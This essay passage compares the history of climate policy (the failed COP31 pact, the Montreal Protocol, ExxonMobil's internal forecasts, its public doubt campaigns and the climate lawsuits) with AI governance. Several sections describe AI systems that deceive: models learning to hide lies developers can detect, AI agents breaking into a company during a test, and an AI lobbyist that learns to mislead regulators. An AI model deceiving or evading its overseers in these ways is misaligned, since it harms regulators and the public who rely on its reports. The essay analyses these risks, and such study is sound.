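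Forty-seven years after Charney's report, some of the argument was still about the basic science. The Saudi energy minister said at one meeting that there was no evidence that fossil fuels caused climate change, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard that cited people familiar with the meeting.

Yet the countries that formally stopped the pact wanted it to go further. National Herald reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands objected to the final text, while China and India did not. In earlier years the European Union and the most vulnerable countries had usually accepted a weak deal to keep the process going, but this time they decided that no deal was better.

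Other participants blame the European Union. Many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its faults, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account from the Third World Network, which campaigns for those countries. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then raised objections over trade. The EU said publicly that it objected because the text left out fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments. All of these sources had a stake in the dispute, and there is no public record of the private meetings that could settle it.

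Panama proposed opening the way to decisions by simple majority. Sources disagree on how many countries supported the stronger text, so it is unclear whether a vote would have saved it. The news agency IPS reported on allAfrica that more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm the Dubai agreement. A two-thirds majority of the 196 countries attending would have needed 131. Chatterjee and Kung reply that blocs that together include more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand. Both claims may be true, because IPS counts support for repeating what governments had agreed in Dubai, while Chatterjee and Kung are discussing a new "roadmap" for carrying it out. The EU could well have lost a vote on the roadmap.

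Majority voting would also have had little effect on the countries that lost. Indu Murthy, an Indian climate researcher quoted in National Herald, points out that a majority can pass a decision but cannot force anyone to cut emissions, and that countries that keep losing may leave. The exit clauses make leaving easy. Reluctant governments would still control their own oilfields and power stations if they lost the veto that consensus gives them over the wording.

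At COP31 in Antalya, a large group of countries rejected a cover decision to which the hosts had given so much attention. Alden Meyer, a veteran observer quoted by Business Standard, said this was new. Most COPs, including some since 2009, have produced no cover decision, and the rules did not require one. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* and IBTimes UK both call Antalya the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, so their claim needs qualifying.

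The Turkish presidency counted agreement on 36 agenda items. Countries also extended a programme to help workers and communities through the shift to clean energy, moved a climate adaptation fund fully under the Paris Agreement, and adopted guidance on international carbon markets. Outside the formal talks, more than 80 countries backed the 35% electricity target as a voluntary goal.

They failed to agree on the items most directly related to emissions. These included the programme on cutting emissions and the guidance on what national pledges should contain, according to Chatterjee and Kung. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft on cutting emissions, according to the Delhi think tank CSE in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Governments also deadlocked over how the convention takes its decisions, and moved that item to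 the next year's agenda.

On 3 December Stiell announced that his staff would advise host countries more closely and focus more on whether governments keep existing promises. The reforms leave the consensus rule in place (The Straits Times, *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*, 2026).

### Why the ozone treaty did better

Governments responded very differently to the gases that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in the sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had settled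 what caused the hole. The treaty at first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to phase these out completely. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the Rio climate convention 13 years after Charney's report. Unlike the protocol, the convention did not require any country to cut emissions.

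A common but incomplete explanation is that few companies made CFCs. The largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but fossil fuel production is fairly concentrated too. DuPont also had less to lose than an oil company does. CFCs were a minor part of its business, and it could expect to sell the chemicals that replaced them, whereas Saudi Aramco has no comparable substitute for its oil.

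Substitutes also made the cuts cheap. The ten countries in the example gain by free riding because a cut that costs a country $50 saves it only $20. If a substitute lowered the cost to $15, each country would gain by making the cut, whatever the others did. Cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals were much closer to this second case. US officials estimated that even if no other country joined in, the skin cancers a phase-out prevented among Americans would make it worth many times its cost. In 1987 some uses still had no good substitute, and manufacturers were still developing some for refrigerators, but they had reason to think they would succeed.

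The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. If a cut still costs a country $50, and refusing to make it leaves the country $30 better off overall, a penalty of more than $30 removes the gain from free riding. A country can leave the Montreal Protocol on a year's notice, much as it can leave the Paris Agreement, but it would then have trouble buying or selling the controlled chemicals.

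Unlike the climate convention, the treaty lets a two-thirds majority of its members tighten the limits on a chemical it already controls, and the change binds those who voted against it. Members have always agreed without a vote, but that might have been harder if a single country could have blocked a change indefinitely.

Of these features, the low cost of the cuts probably mattered most. The United States acted on spray cans nine years before any treaty or trade ban, so its government evidently thought some cuts were worth making alone. The trade ban then gave hesitant countries a reason to join, and a fund to help poorer countries switch made joining easier for them. This ranking is a judgement based on a single success, in which several favourable conditions occurred together.

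A trade penalty would be harder to apply to carbon dioxide than to CFCs. CFCs went into a limited range of products, while almost everything a country exports takes energy to make. The European Union has begun to charge importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and some other goods. IPS reports that developing countries attacked this charge at COP31 as a barrier to their exports, and that the dispute remained unresolved.

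### Carlsmith's case that warnings are not enough

Some people who study AI risk take comfort in the idea that dangerous systems will show warning signs. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that if AI improves gradually, people should see signs of a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in frightening ways.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks this is too optimistic. He writes about AI systems that try to gain power over people because their objectives are wrong. He calls the early signs "warning shots", such as a fairly weak system lying to its developers or breaking out of a closed test environment. He agrees that such events should worry everyone, and he would rather they came early, when people can still control the system and have time to study what went wrong.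 But he gives three reasons why warning shots may not prevent a catastrophe.

Developers who recognise a problem may still fail to solve it, and a hasty fix can make it harder to see. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its developers can detect. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system is better at predicting what its developers will notice. Good behaviour could therefore mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that the system has learned to hide it. Even if everyone understands the danger, some developers may go ahead for profit, power or a lead over their rivals, which puts pressure on the careful ones to do the same.

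Carlsmith uses climate change to support the third reason. He dates the first greenhouse calculations to 1896, high-level political attention to the late 1960s and the start of scientific consensus to the 1980s. More than 30 years later, he writes, the problem was unsolved and getting worse, partly because so many actors contributed to it without bearing the consequences. This history is good evidence for the third reason but has no bearing on the second, because carbon dioxide does not behave differently when it is being measured.

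Carlsmith also concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Harm from AI might come sooner, be more direct and be easier to trace to whoever caused it. Elsewhere he adds that the people who decide to release a dangerous system could suffer for it themselves, perhaps at once, whereas an emitter's own losses are small and delayed. These differences would make governments and companies more likely to heed a warning. But he argues that each release may add only a little risk, as each tonne of carbon dioxide adds only a little warming, so a catastrophe could build up from many decisions that each looked acceptable.

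Carlsmith's concessions apply better to sudden failures than to a gradual loss of habitability. People would notice an AI system's attack on a power grid that day, and investigators could look for the source. But if thousands of automated factories drained the groundwater under a continent, the harm would be gradual and no single factory would be plainly to blame. An AI-run economy of the kind Critch describes would lack most of the advantages Carlsmith grants, and in this respect it would resemble the climate case more closely than Carlsmith's own scenario does.

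The ozone treaty is evidence against the view that governments normally respond to scientists' warnings as they have to climate change. Governments acted on a warning about an invisible gas, despite initial resistance from the industry, when acting was cheap and refusing was expensive. The treaty is still consistent with Carlsmith's claim, which is only that warnings fail "at least in some cases". Carlsmith also notes that competition among drug companies has not led to a general collapse in safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market keep standards up.

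The price of the safer alternative would largely determine whether AI producers were more like the makers of CFCs or the sellers of oil. If an AI system that protected groundwater ran a factory almost as profitably as one that did not, governments could require it at little cost and use a trade ban to deal with countries that refused. If protecting the water meant giving up much of the output, governments would be in the same position as the country that pays $50 to save itself $20.

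In the ozone case, governments took 13 years to produce a treaty and many more to phase out the chemicals, while factories kept making them at an ordinary human pace. An economy that could double its industry within a few years might do most of its damage before such a treaty took effect. Governments would also need measurements they could trust. Independent scientists measured the ozone layer with their own instruments, but in an AI-run economy the AI producers might operate both the wells and the gauges.

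## What fossil fuel companies knew and how they resisted regulation

Oil companies received the same warnings as governments, and some of them did research that confirmed the danger. For decades afterwards, they and their trade associations told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. This made it harder for governments to respond, which merely ignoring the warnings would not have done.

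### What the industry knew

In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller warned the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association of the US oil industry, that burning fossil fuels could warm the Earth enough to melt the ice cap. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's public communications, recounted this in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024. In 1965 the API's president, Frank Ikard, told its annual meeting about the report that President Johnson's science advisers had just published.

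The historian Benjamin Franta dates the oil industry's awareness of global warming to the 1950s (*Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming*, 2018). Other researchers have found documents showing similar awareness in the coal industry in the 1960s, at Ford, General Motors and the French oil company Total in the 1970s, and at Shell in the 1980s.

Exxon then studied the question itself. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 1982 Exxon's research division circulated a briefing to managers, for company use only, that contained the company's own forecast of the warming.

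A 1983 report by Mobil, which had not yet merged with Exxon, described the greenhouse effect and cautioned that governments might restrict fossil fuels because of it. The report also mentioned considerable scientific uncertainty, which was fair at the time. A company can receive a warning like this without believing it. Forecasts are better evidence of what a company expected, because researchers can compare them with what happened.

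### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) made that comparison in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists and found 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside researchers.

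Supran and his co-authors applied the two tests that Hausfather and colleagues had used on academic projections. The first compared projected and observed warming over time, and 10 of the 16 projections matched (63%). Because some graphs contained several scenarios, they also counted each graph or table once, and 10 of 12 matched (83%). The second test adjusted for wrong guesses about future greenhouse gas levels, and 12 of the 16 projections matched.

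They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a forecast of no warming)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming a constant temperature scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, so their typical error was about a third of the error from assuming no change. The academic and government projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested averaged 69%. James Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38 and 66%, depending on the scenario. Exxon projected average warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the academic projections.

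Seven of the 16 projections came from a single model that Exxon's scientists and their colleagues used in 1985, so those seven would tend to be right or wrong together. The earliest projection, which Black took from outside research, predicted too much warming. But the 12 projections from Exxon's own models did slightly better than the full set, so the company's record does not depend on outside research.

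Exxon's scientists also correctly estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. The median of their estimates, made between 1979 and 1985, was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

The case against Exxon concerns what it told others about climate change. The company knew about as much as academic scientists did. Its scientists published many of their results, and governments had Charney's report from 1979, so Exxon did not have secret knowledge that would have changed how governments responded, as the phrase "Exxon knew" can suggest.

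### What Exxon told the public

In 2015 Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. But in 1982 the company had forecast that the world would be 1.3°C warmer at the higher level than at the lower one. An earlier chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming, although the IPCC had been reporting a human influence on the climate for five years.

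Selected quotations can mislead, so Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tried to measure how the companies' statements differed across the whole record. They classified 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company, including 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) that ran in *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

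The researchers checked whether each document acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by people, or expressed doubt about it. To allow for honest uncertainty, they counted doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable until 1995. One researcher classified every document, and both independently classified a sample of 36 to check that they agreed.

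About 80% of the internal ExxonMobil documents that Supran and Oreskes studied, and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers, acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. Documents that more people were likely to read contained more doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and accused activists of paying for and writing it. The company maintains that its public statements were consistent with its understanding of the science, and points out that its scientists have published openly since the 1980s. Its *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes the accusations as a coordinated campaign to stigmatise the company.

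Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a more specific reply, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). He objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3% of the companies' advertorials in the newspaper and had not clearly distinguished Exxon from Mobil, which merged only in 1999.

The objection about the sample is weak. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answer that most of the advertorials were about other subjects and that at most 4% took any position on human-caused warming. They later examined 1,448 advertisements and reached the same conclusion with more confidence.

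The objection about the merger is stronger, because a memo in Exxon's files does not prove that Mobil's managers knew their advertisements were misleading. Supran and Oreskes reply with Mobil's 1983 report, but that report summarises what outside scientists thought and is much weaker evidence than Exxon's research programme. Still, the objection does not apply to the merged company, which had inherited Exxon's scientists and continued to express doubt in public.

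Both sides also question each other's motives. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and Supran and Oreskes have advised plaintiffs in some of the lawsuits against the industry. ExxonMobil paid for the critical review that Swarup cites. These interests are good reasons to check the evidence, which anyone can do because the documents are public.

### How the industry manufactured doubt

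The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the method to the tobacco industry in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. On its advice, they set up a committee to fund research. Much of that research was sound, but it tended to focus on other causes of cancer, and the companies could cite it as a sign that scientists had not settled the question. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo explaining the aim.

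Some people who had worked for the tobacco industry later disputed the cause of climate change. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. He then helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which argued from 1989 that the sun could explain the warming. Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his colleagues cared less about money than about politics. They were Cold War physicists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

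Fossil fuel companies also paid for contrarian research directly. Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who attributed recent warming largely to the sun, received more than $1.2 million from companies and groups with an interest in fossil fuels. Journalists who wanted to be fair would often quote both sides as long as someone with credentials disagreed, so such a researcher could get press coverage without persuading other scientists.

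The companies also spoke through organisations with neutral names. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions and disputed the science supporting those limits. In 1995 the coalition's technical advisers wrote in a draft guide that contrarian theories did not offer convincing arguments against the standard view that greenhouse gas emissions change the climate. The coalition removed that part before distributing the guide.

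Franta's *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (2021) found that the API was already publishing misleading claims about climate change in 1980. The claims appeared in a policy booklet that called for decades of growth in coal, oil and gas, according to DeSmog's *In Their Own Words* (2021). Historians had previously dated the start of organised denial to the year the coalition was founded.

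Fossil fuel companies made it a policy to stress uncertainty. An Exxon memo of 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. A 1998 memo from the API defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. This strategy is effective because the uncertainty is partly real. Scientists did not know exactly how much warming to expect, so the companies could quote them accurately while leaving out that the scientists' range, like Exxon's own projections, did not include zero warming.

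As denial became less believable, the companies began arguing for delay instead. They accepted the science but argued that action would cost too much, that other countries should go first, or that new technology would deal with the problem later. BP promoted a calculator that let people work out their own carbon footprint, which shifted attention from the company's choices to its customers'.

In 2021 a Greenpeace investigator secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist. McCoy admitted the company had fought some of the science and had joined "shadow groups" to oppose early efforts, though he added that none of this was illegal. He also said the company supported a carbon tax in public partly because it did not expect one to pass. ExxonMobil's chief executive condemned the remarks and said they did not represent the company's position.

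### Where the lawsuits stand

American cities, counties and states have filed dozens of lawsuits that use these documents as evidence. The most important in late 2026 is from Boulder, Colorado, where the city and county sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 over the cost of floods, wildfires and drought. In May 2025 Colorado's highest court voted 5–2 to let the case proceed, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court.

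The court heard the appeal on 5 October 2026. The companies argued that federal law leaves no room for such a claim. According to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026), their lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, said that otherwise some 90,000 municipalities could make national energy policy through juries. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the city was not trying to reduce emissions. He said the companies could sell as much fuel as they liked but would have to pay for some of the damage resulting from their deception.

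The justices disagreed about whether that distinction is valid. Brett Kavanaugh saw no difference between ordering damages and regulating emissions, while Elena Kagan compared the case to the states' lawsuits against cigarette companies in the 1990s, according to Grist's *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (2026). Those companies had to pay and change their marketing, but they kept selling cigarettes.

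*How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 20 November. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the court could split 4–4, which would let Boulder's suit continue. A broad ruling for the companies could end more than two dozen similar claims, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). A win for Boulder would only allow its case to go to trial, eight years after it sued.

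State legislatures have also tried to make fossil fuel companies pay whether or not they had deceived anyone. New York passed a law in 2024 that would charge the largest companies $75 billion over 25 years towards protecting the state from climate damage. Two federal judges struck it down in August and September 2026, and New York has appealed, according to The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026).

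In the August ruling, the judge held that Congress had authorized a federal agency to regulate these emissions. She considered it irrelevant that the agency had since withdrawn the finding its own climate rules were based on. Companies can therefore defeat a state's law by appealing to federal authority that the federal government is not using.

Some cases are still moving forward. On 24 November, a Washington State appeals court denied a quick review to oil companies trying to end a deception case brought by two Native American tribes (Adlin, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*, 2026). In 2022, the Philippine Commission on Human Rights found that large producers had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science and might be liable for it.

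ExxonMobil also won a trial in 2019, when a New York judge ruled that the state had failed to prove that the company misled investors about how it accounted for future climate costs. The judge said that his decision did not absolve the company of contributing to climate change.

Liability would raise the price an emitter sets for itself. In the earlier example, a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage and costs the company's owners $0.0002. If courts reliably made the company pay even a tenth of the damage, each tonne would cost it $20. But a company will change its behaviour only if it expects to pay for emissions from fuel it has yet to sell. The Boulder case has gone eight years without a trial, so the company has little reason to expect that.

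### Whether governments would have delayed anyway

The industry's lawyers attribute emissions to the people who use fuel. Shanmugam told the Supreme Court that under Boulder's theory, the city could sue him for filling up his car. People burn petrol because they want to drive, and they knew about global warming for most of the years in which emissions grew fastest. On this view, governments delayed action mainly because voters dislike paying more for fuel.

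Several episodes support this view. In France, where climate denial has had much less influence than in the United States, the government dropped a planned fuel tax increase after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018. Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025, although most households had received more in rebates than they paid directly. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, and many of those senators accepted the science.

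Washington State voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016, with about 59% against, when the oil industry spent relatively little to oppose it. In 2018 they rejected a carbon fee, with about 57% against, after oil companies spent some $30 million to oppose it. The two proposals differed in other ways, so the results do not show that the money had no effect, but the 2016 vote shows that a carbon tax could fail without heavy industry spending.

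The conduct of state-owned producers, which include the ten largest, is even harder to explain by deception. China's government had access to the same science as everyone else, and it expanded its coal industry because it wanted cheap power, not because of Mobil's advertisements in *The New York Times*.

Yet voters' dislike of fuel prices is partly connected to the industry's campaign. How much people will pay to prevent a harm depends on how likely they think it is and what they believe the remedy would cost. Supran testified that frightening people about the economy was part of the same strategy as denying the science. Franta found that economists paid by the API estimated the costs of climate policy but left out the benefits, and that politicians cited these studies when they opposed the Kyoto Protocol.

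The campaign probably mattered most in the United States, where the companies concentrated it and where a narrow majority can decide a climate law. American delay also gave other countries a reason to wait. Even without the campaign, climate policy would have faced countries that left emissions cuts to others, governments that exported oil, and voters who relied on cars. The deception made the problem worse, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

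The evidence suggests that fossil fuel producers could have caused much of the same delay and harm even if they had told the truth about their products. Honesty alone may therefore not keep another industry from a similar outcome.

### AI companies that warn about their own products

The leading AI companies have been far more open about the dangers of their products than the oil companies were. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. In July seven companies promised the White House to have outsiders test their systems before release.

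AI companies went further in 2026. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to control the speed of its progress, and Altman agreed. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules the same month, according to Reuters. No oil company made a comparable request in the 1980s.

Over the same period, some of these companies opposed particular rules. In 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive AI models and made them liable for certain catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously supported the amended bill, which the governor vetoed.

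People in the AI industry also fund election campaigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are major backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes state-by-state regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour such laws.

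OpenAI objected to the California bill on the grounds that safety rules for the most advanced AI should come from the national government. ExxonMobil objects to Boulder's lawsuit on similar grounds, saying that "climate policy shouldn't be set through fragmented state‑court actions" (Fortune, 2026). The argument is reasonable in both cases, because neither carbon dioxide nor software stays within a state. But New York's experience shows that it can leave a gap in regulation if national authority blocks the states and the national government then does nothing. Whether a company supports a specific national bill that would cost it money is a better sign of its intentions than this argument.

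Unlike the oil companies, AI companies openly warn that their products could be dangerous and seldom deny it, so nobody needs to spend decades extracting that admission from their files. They still resist regulation by disputing who should make the rules, how soon, and how strict the rules should be. Oil companies turned to the same arguments after denial stopped working, although AI companies disagree with one another about them more than most oil companies did.

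AI companies' openness may not last. Exxon's most candid research dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when no government was close to restricting fossil fuels. The industry's largest campaign began around 1989, after governments had started to discuss limits. The API's 1980 claims show that the industry was not consistently candid before then, but the prospect of limits gave companies a stronger incentive to resist. AI companies have not yet faced a binding rule that would shut down their main business, so their behaviour so far is weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

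A company can also endorse a general warning while disputing every particular harm. The 2023 statement mentions extinction but not how it would happen, so a company could stand by it and still deny that its customers' factories were draining a particular aquifer.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner on lessons for AI safety, identifies two further obstacles to regulating AI. AI companies promise benefits on the scale of curing cancer, which nobody claimed for fossil fuels, and this makes restraint harder to argue for. The writer also suspects that the idea of an AI race with China is convenient for American companies that want to avoid strict rules at home.

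The same essay discusses the reaction after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Many people took it as a warning, but others soon answered that it had been a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. The essay compares this to the way shock fades and attention moves on after floods and heatwaves, which happened in this case without OpenAI having to deny anything.

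Warnings could protect AI companies in court. Boulder's case depends on the claim that ExxonMobil deceived people, and it is difficult to accuse a company of hiding a danger it has announced. The health warnings that US law required on cigarette packets gave their makers similar protection. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law barred smokers from suing over a failure to give further warnings, though smokers could still sue for fraud. But an AI company's warnings would also help plaintiffs by proving that it had foreseen the harm. Whether that was enough to win would depend on how far the law held the company responsible for what its customers did.

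### If AI systems did the lobbying

What historians know about the oil campaign comes from people. Exxon's scientists wrote memos, managers kept them, and journalists found them decades later. Keith McCoy, an Exxon lobbyist, described the company's lobbying to someone he thought was a recruiter. In an AI-run economy, an AI producer's systems might handle its research, advertising and dealings with regulators, so much of this kind of evidence might never exist.

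Companies might also deceive regulators without planning to. Suppose a company trains a system to win approval for new factories by rewarding it when regulators say yes. The system may learn that officials approve more often when they read about uncertainties in the groundwater data, and start to emphasise those uncertainties even though no executive wrote a memo telling it to. If a thousand companies used similar systems, they could produce the equivalent of the API's campaign, with the harm that doubt causes, without coordinating.

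AI would also make doubt easier to produce. The oil companies had to find scientists willing to lend their names, and there were never many. An AI system could write hundreds of technically competent reports, each raising a different objection, and a regulator's staff would have to answer them all. The staff would probably use AI for this too, perhaps from the same supplier.

AI systems can be copied and rerun, which could make their deception easier to catch than that of a human executive such as Lee Raymond, who decided to question the science in 2000. An investigator could give a copy of an AI lobbyist the same data many times and see whether its public claims matched its private forecasts. Supran and Oreskes made this kind of comparison with 187 documents, but regulators could make it before the claims had influenced anybody. Regulators would need a legal right of access to the system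 and its records, which companies would have strong reasons to oppose.

Such tests would not prevent resistance that involves no deception. An AI lobbyist could truthfully tell a government that a limit on groundwater would raise prices and send factories to a neighbouring country, and the government might give way for the same reason that France dropped its fuel tax.

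## Whether cheap clean energy shows that markets correct environmental harm

French voters rejected higher petrol prices, and few governments have made the price of fossil fuels reflect the damage they cause. But emissions can also fall because clean alternatives become cheaper. People who give no thought to the climate now buy solar panels and batteries, which optimists take as evidence that markets can correct environmental harm. They argue that competition led firms to burn coal while it was the cheapest source of power, and will lead them to stop now that it is losing that position. If markets reliably work this way, the competitive pressure that Critch fears would also push AI producers towards cleaner methods. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent, that whatever has limited climate harm would be weaker in an AI-run economy, would then be false.

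### What has to fall before emissions do

Economists say an economy has decoupled from its emissions when its output grows faster than its emissions do. The decoupling is relative if emissions still rise, but more slowly than output, and absolute if they fall while the economy grows. Relative decoupling is common but does little for the climate, because each year's carbon dioxide adds to the running total. Absolute decoupling slows the growth of that total, which continues until emissions reach net zero.

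The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya split emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

This equation, the Kaya identity, is true by definition because the units cancel. It can't predict emissions, but it shows that any reduction has to come from at least one of its four factors. In round figures close to today's, 8 billion people earn an average of $20,000 a year, the world uses 3.75 megajoules of energy for each dollar of income, and each megajoule releases 64 grams of carbon dioxide. Multiplying the four gives 38.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

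Suppose growth in population and income per person raises output by 3% a year, while better machines and buildings cut the energy used per dollar of output by 1.5% a year. Energy use then grows by about 1.5% a year. If carbon dioxide per unit of energy falls by 1% a year, emissions still rise by 0.4% a year, which is called relative decoupling because they grow more slowly than output. Absolute decoupling means that emissions fall while output grows, as they would here, by 0.6% a year, if carbon dioxide per unit of energy fell by 2% a year. To halve emissions in 25 years, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide per unit of energy by about 4% a year.

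Population changes slowly, no government seeks lower incomes, and every economy needs energy. Of the factors that determine emissions, only the carbon emitted per unit of energy can approach zero while people stay prosperous, so the optimistic case depends on how quickly clean energy replaces fossil fuel.

### How solar panels and batteries became cheap

The price of solar panels has followed a fairly regular pattern since the 1970s. Each time the world's total installed capacity doubles, the price falls by about a fifth. Economists call such a pattern a learning curve, and many manufactured goods follow one, at different rates:

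cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

At a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings of capacity, roughly a thousandfold increase, cut the cost to 11% of its starting level. Solar panels suit this kind of cost reduction because factories make millions of identical units, so a manufacturer can try a thinner wafer or a faster production line and see the result within months. But a coal power station needs a continuous supply of coal, and coal prices have risen and fallen for more than a century without a lasting decline.

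The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents a kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010 and 41% less than the cheapest new fossil-fuelled alternative. These averages divide the cost of building and running a plant by the electricity it produces, so they leave out most of the cost of supplying power after dark.

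Cheaper batteries are reducing that expense. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion cells had fallen by about 97% since 1991, also at roughly 20% per doubling. IRENA put the cost of complete grid battery systems at $192 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2024, down 93% since 2010.

Most professional forecasters underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

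Way and colleagues then tested simple learning-curve forecasts against the past record of many technologies to measure their typical error, and used the results to estimate the cost of three futures. In the fastest, clean energy replaces nearly all fossil fuel by about 2050. They found this would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping the present energy system, even ignoring climate damage. If they are right, a government that cared only about its own citizens' energy bills would choose the fast transition. In the example of the ten countries, the $50 cut would instead save money, so a country would no longer gain by free riding.

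Buyers have started switching to renewables. In 2025, renewables overtook coal as the world's largest source of electricity, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026). The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) credits renewables with 99% of that year's growth in electricity supply. It estimates that clean electricity could eliminate around 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power generation and road transport.

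Pakistan is perhaps the best example for those who think markets correct environmental harm. Grid electricity there became expensive and unreliable, and in 2024 the country imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mostly from China. Households, farms and factories bought them to save money. The government had not planned the boom, although its rules let owners sell spare power to the grid.

### What lies behind the fall in 2026

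The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives some support to the view that markets correct environmental harm. The project, an international team that compiles the world's carbon accounts each year, expects fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. This would be the first annual fall since the pandemic, but the estimate is preliminary. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), which the project's leader, Pierre Friedlingstein, co-wrote, gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions may not fall at all.

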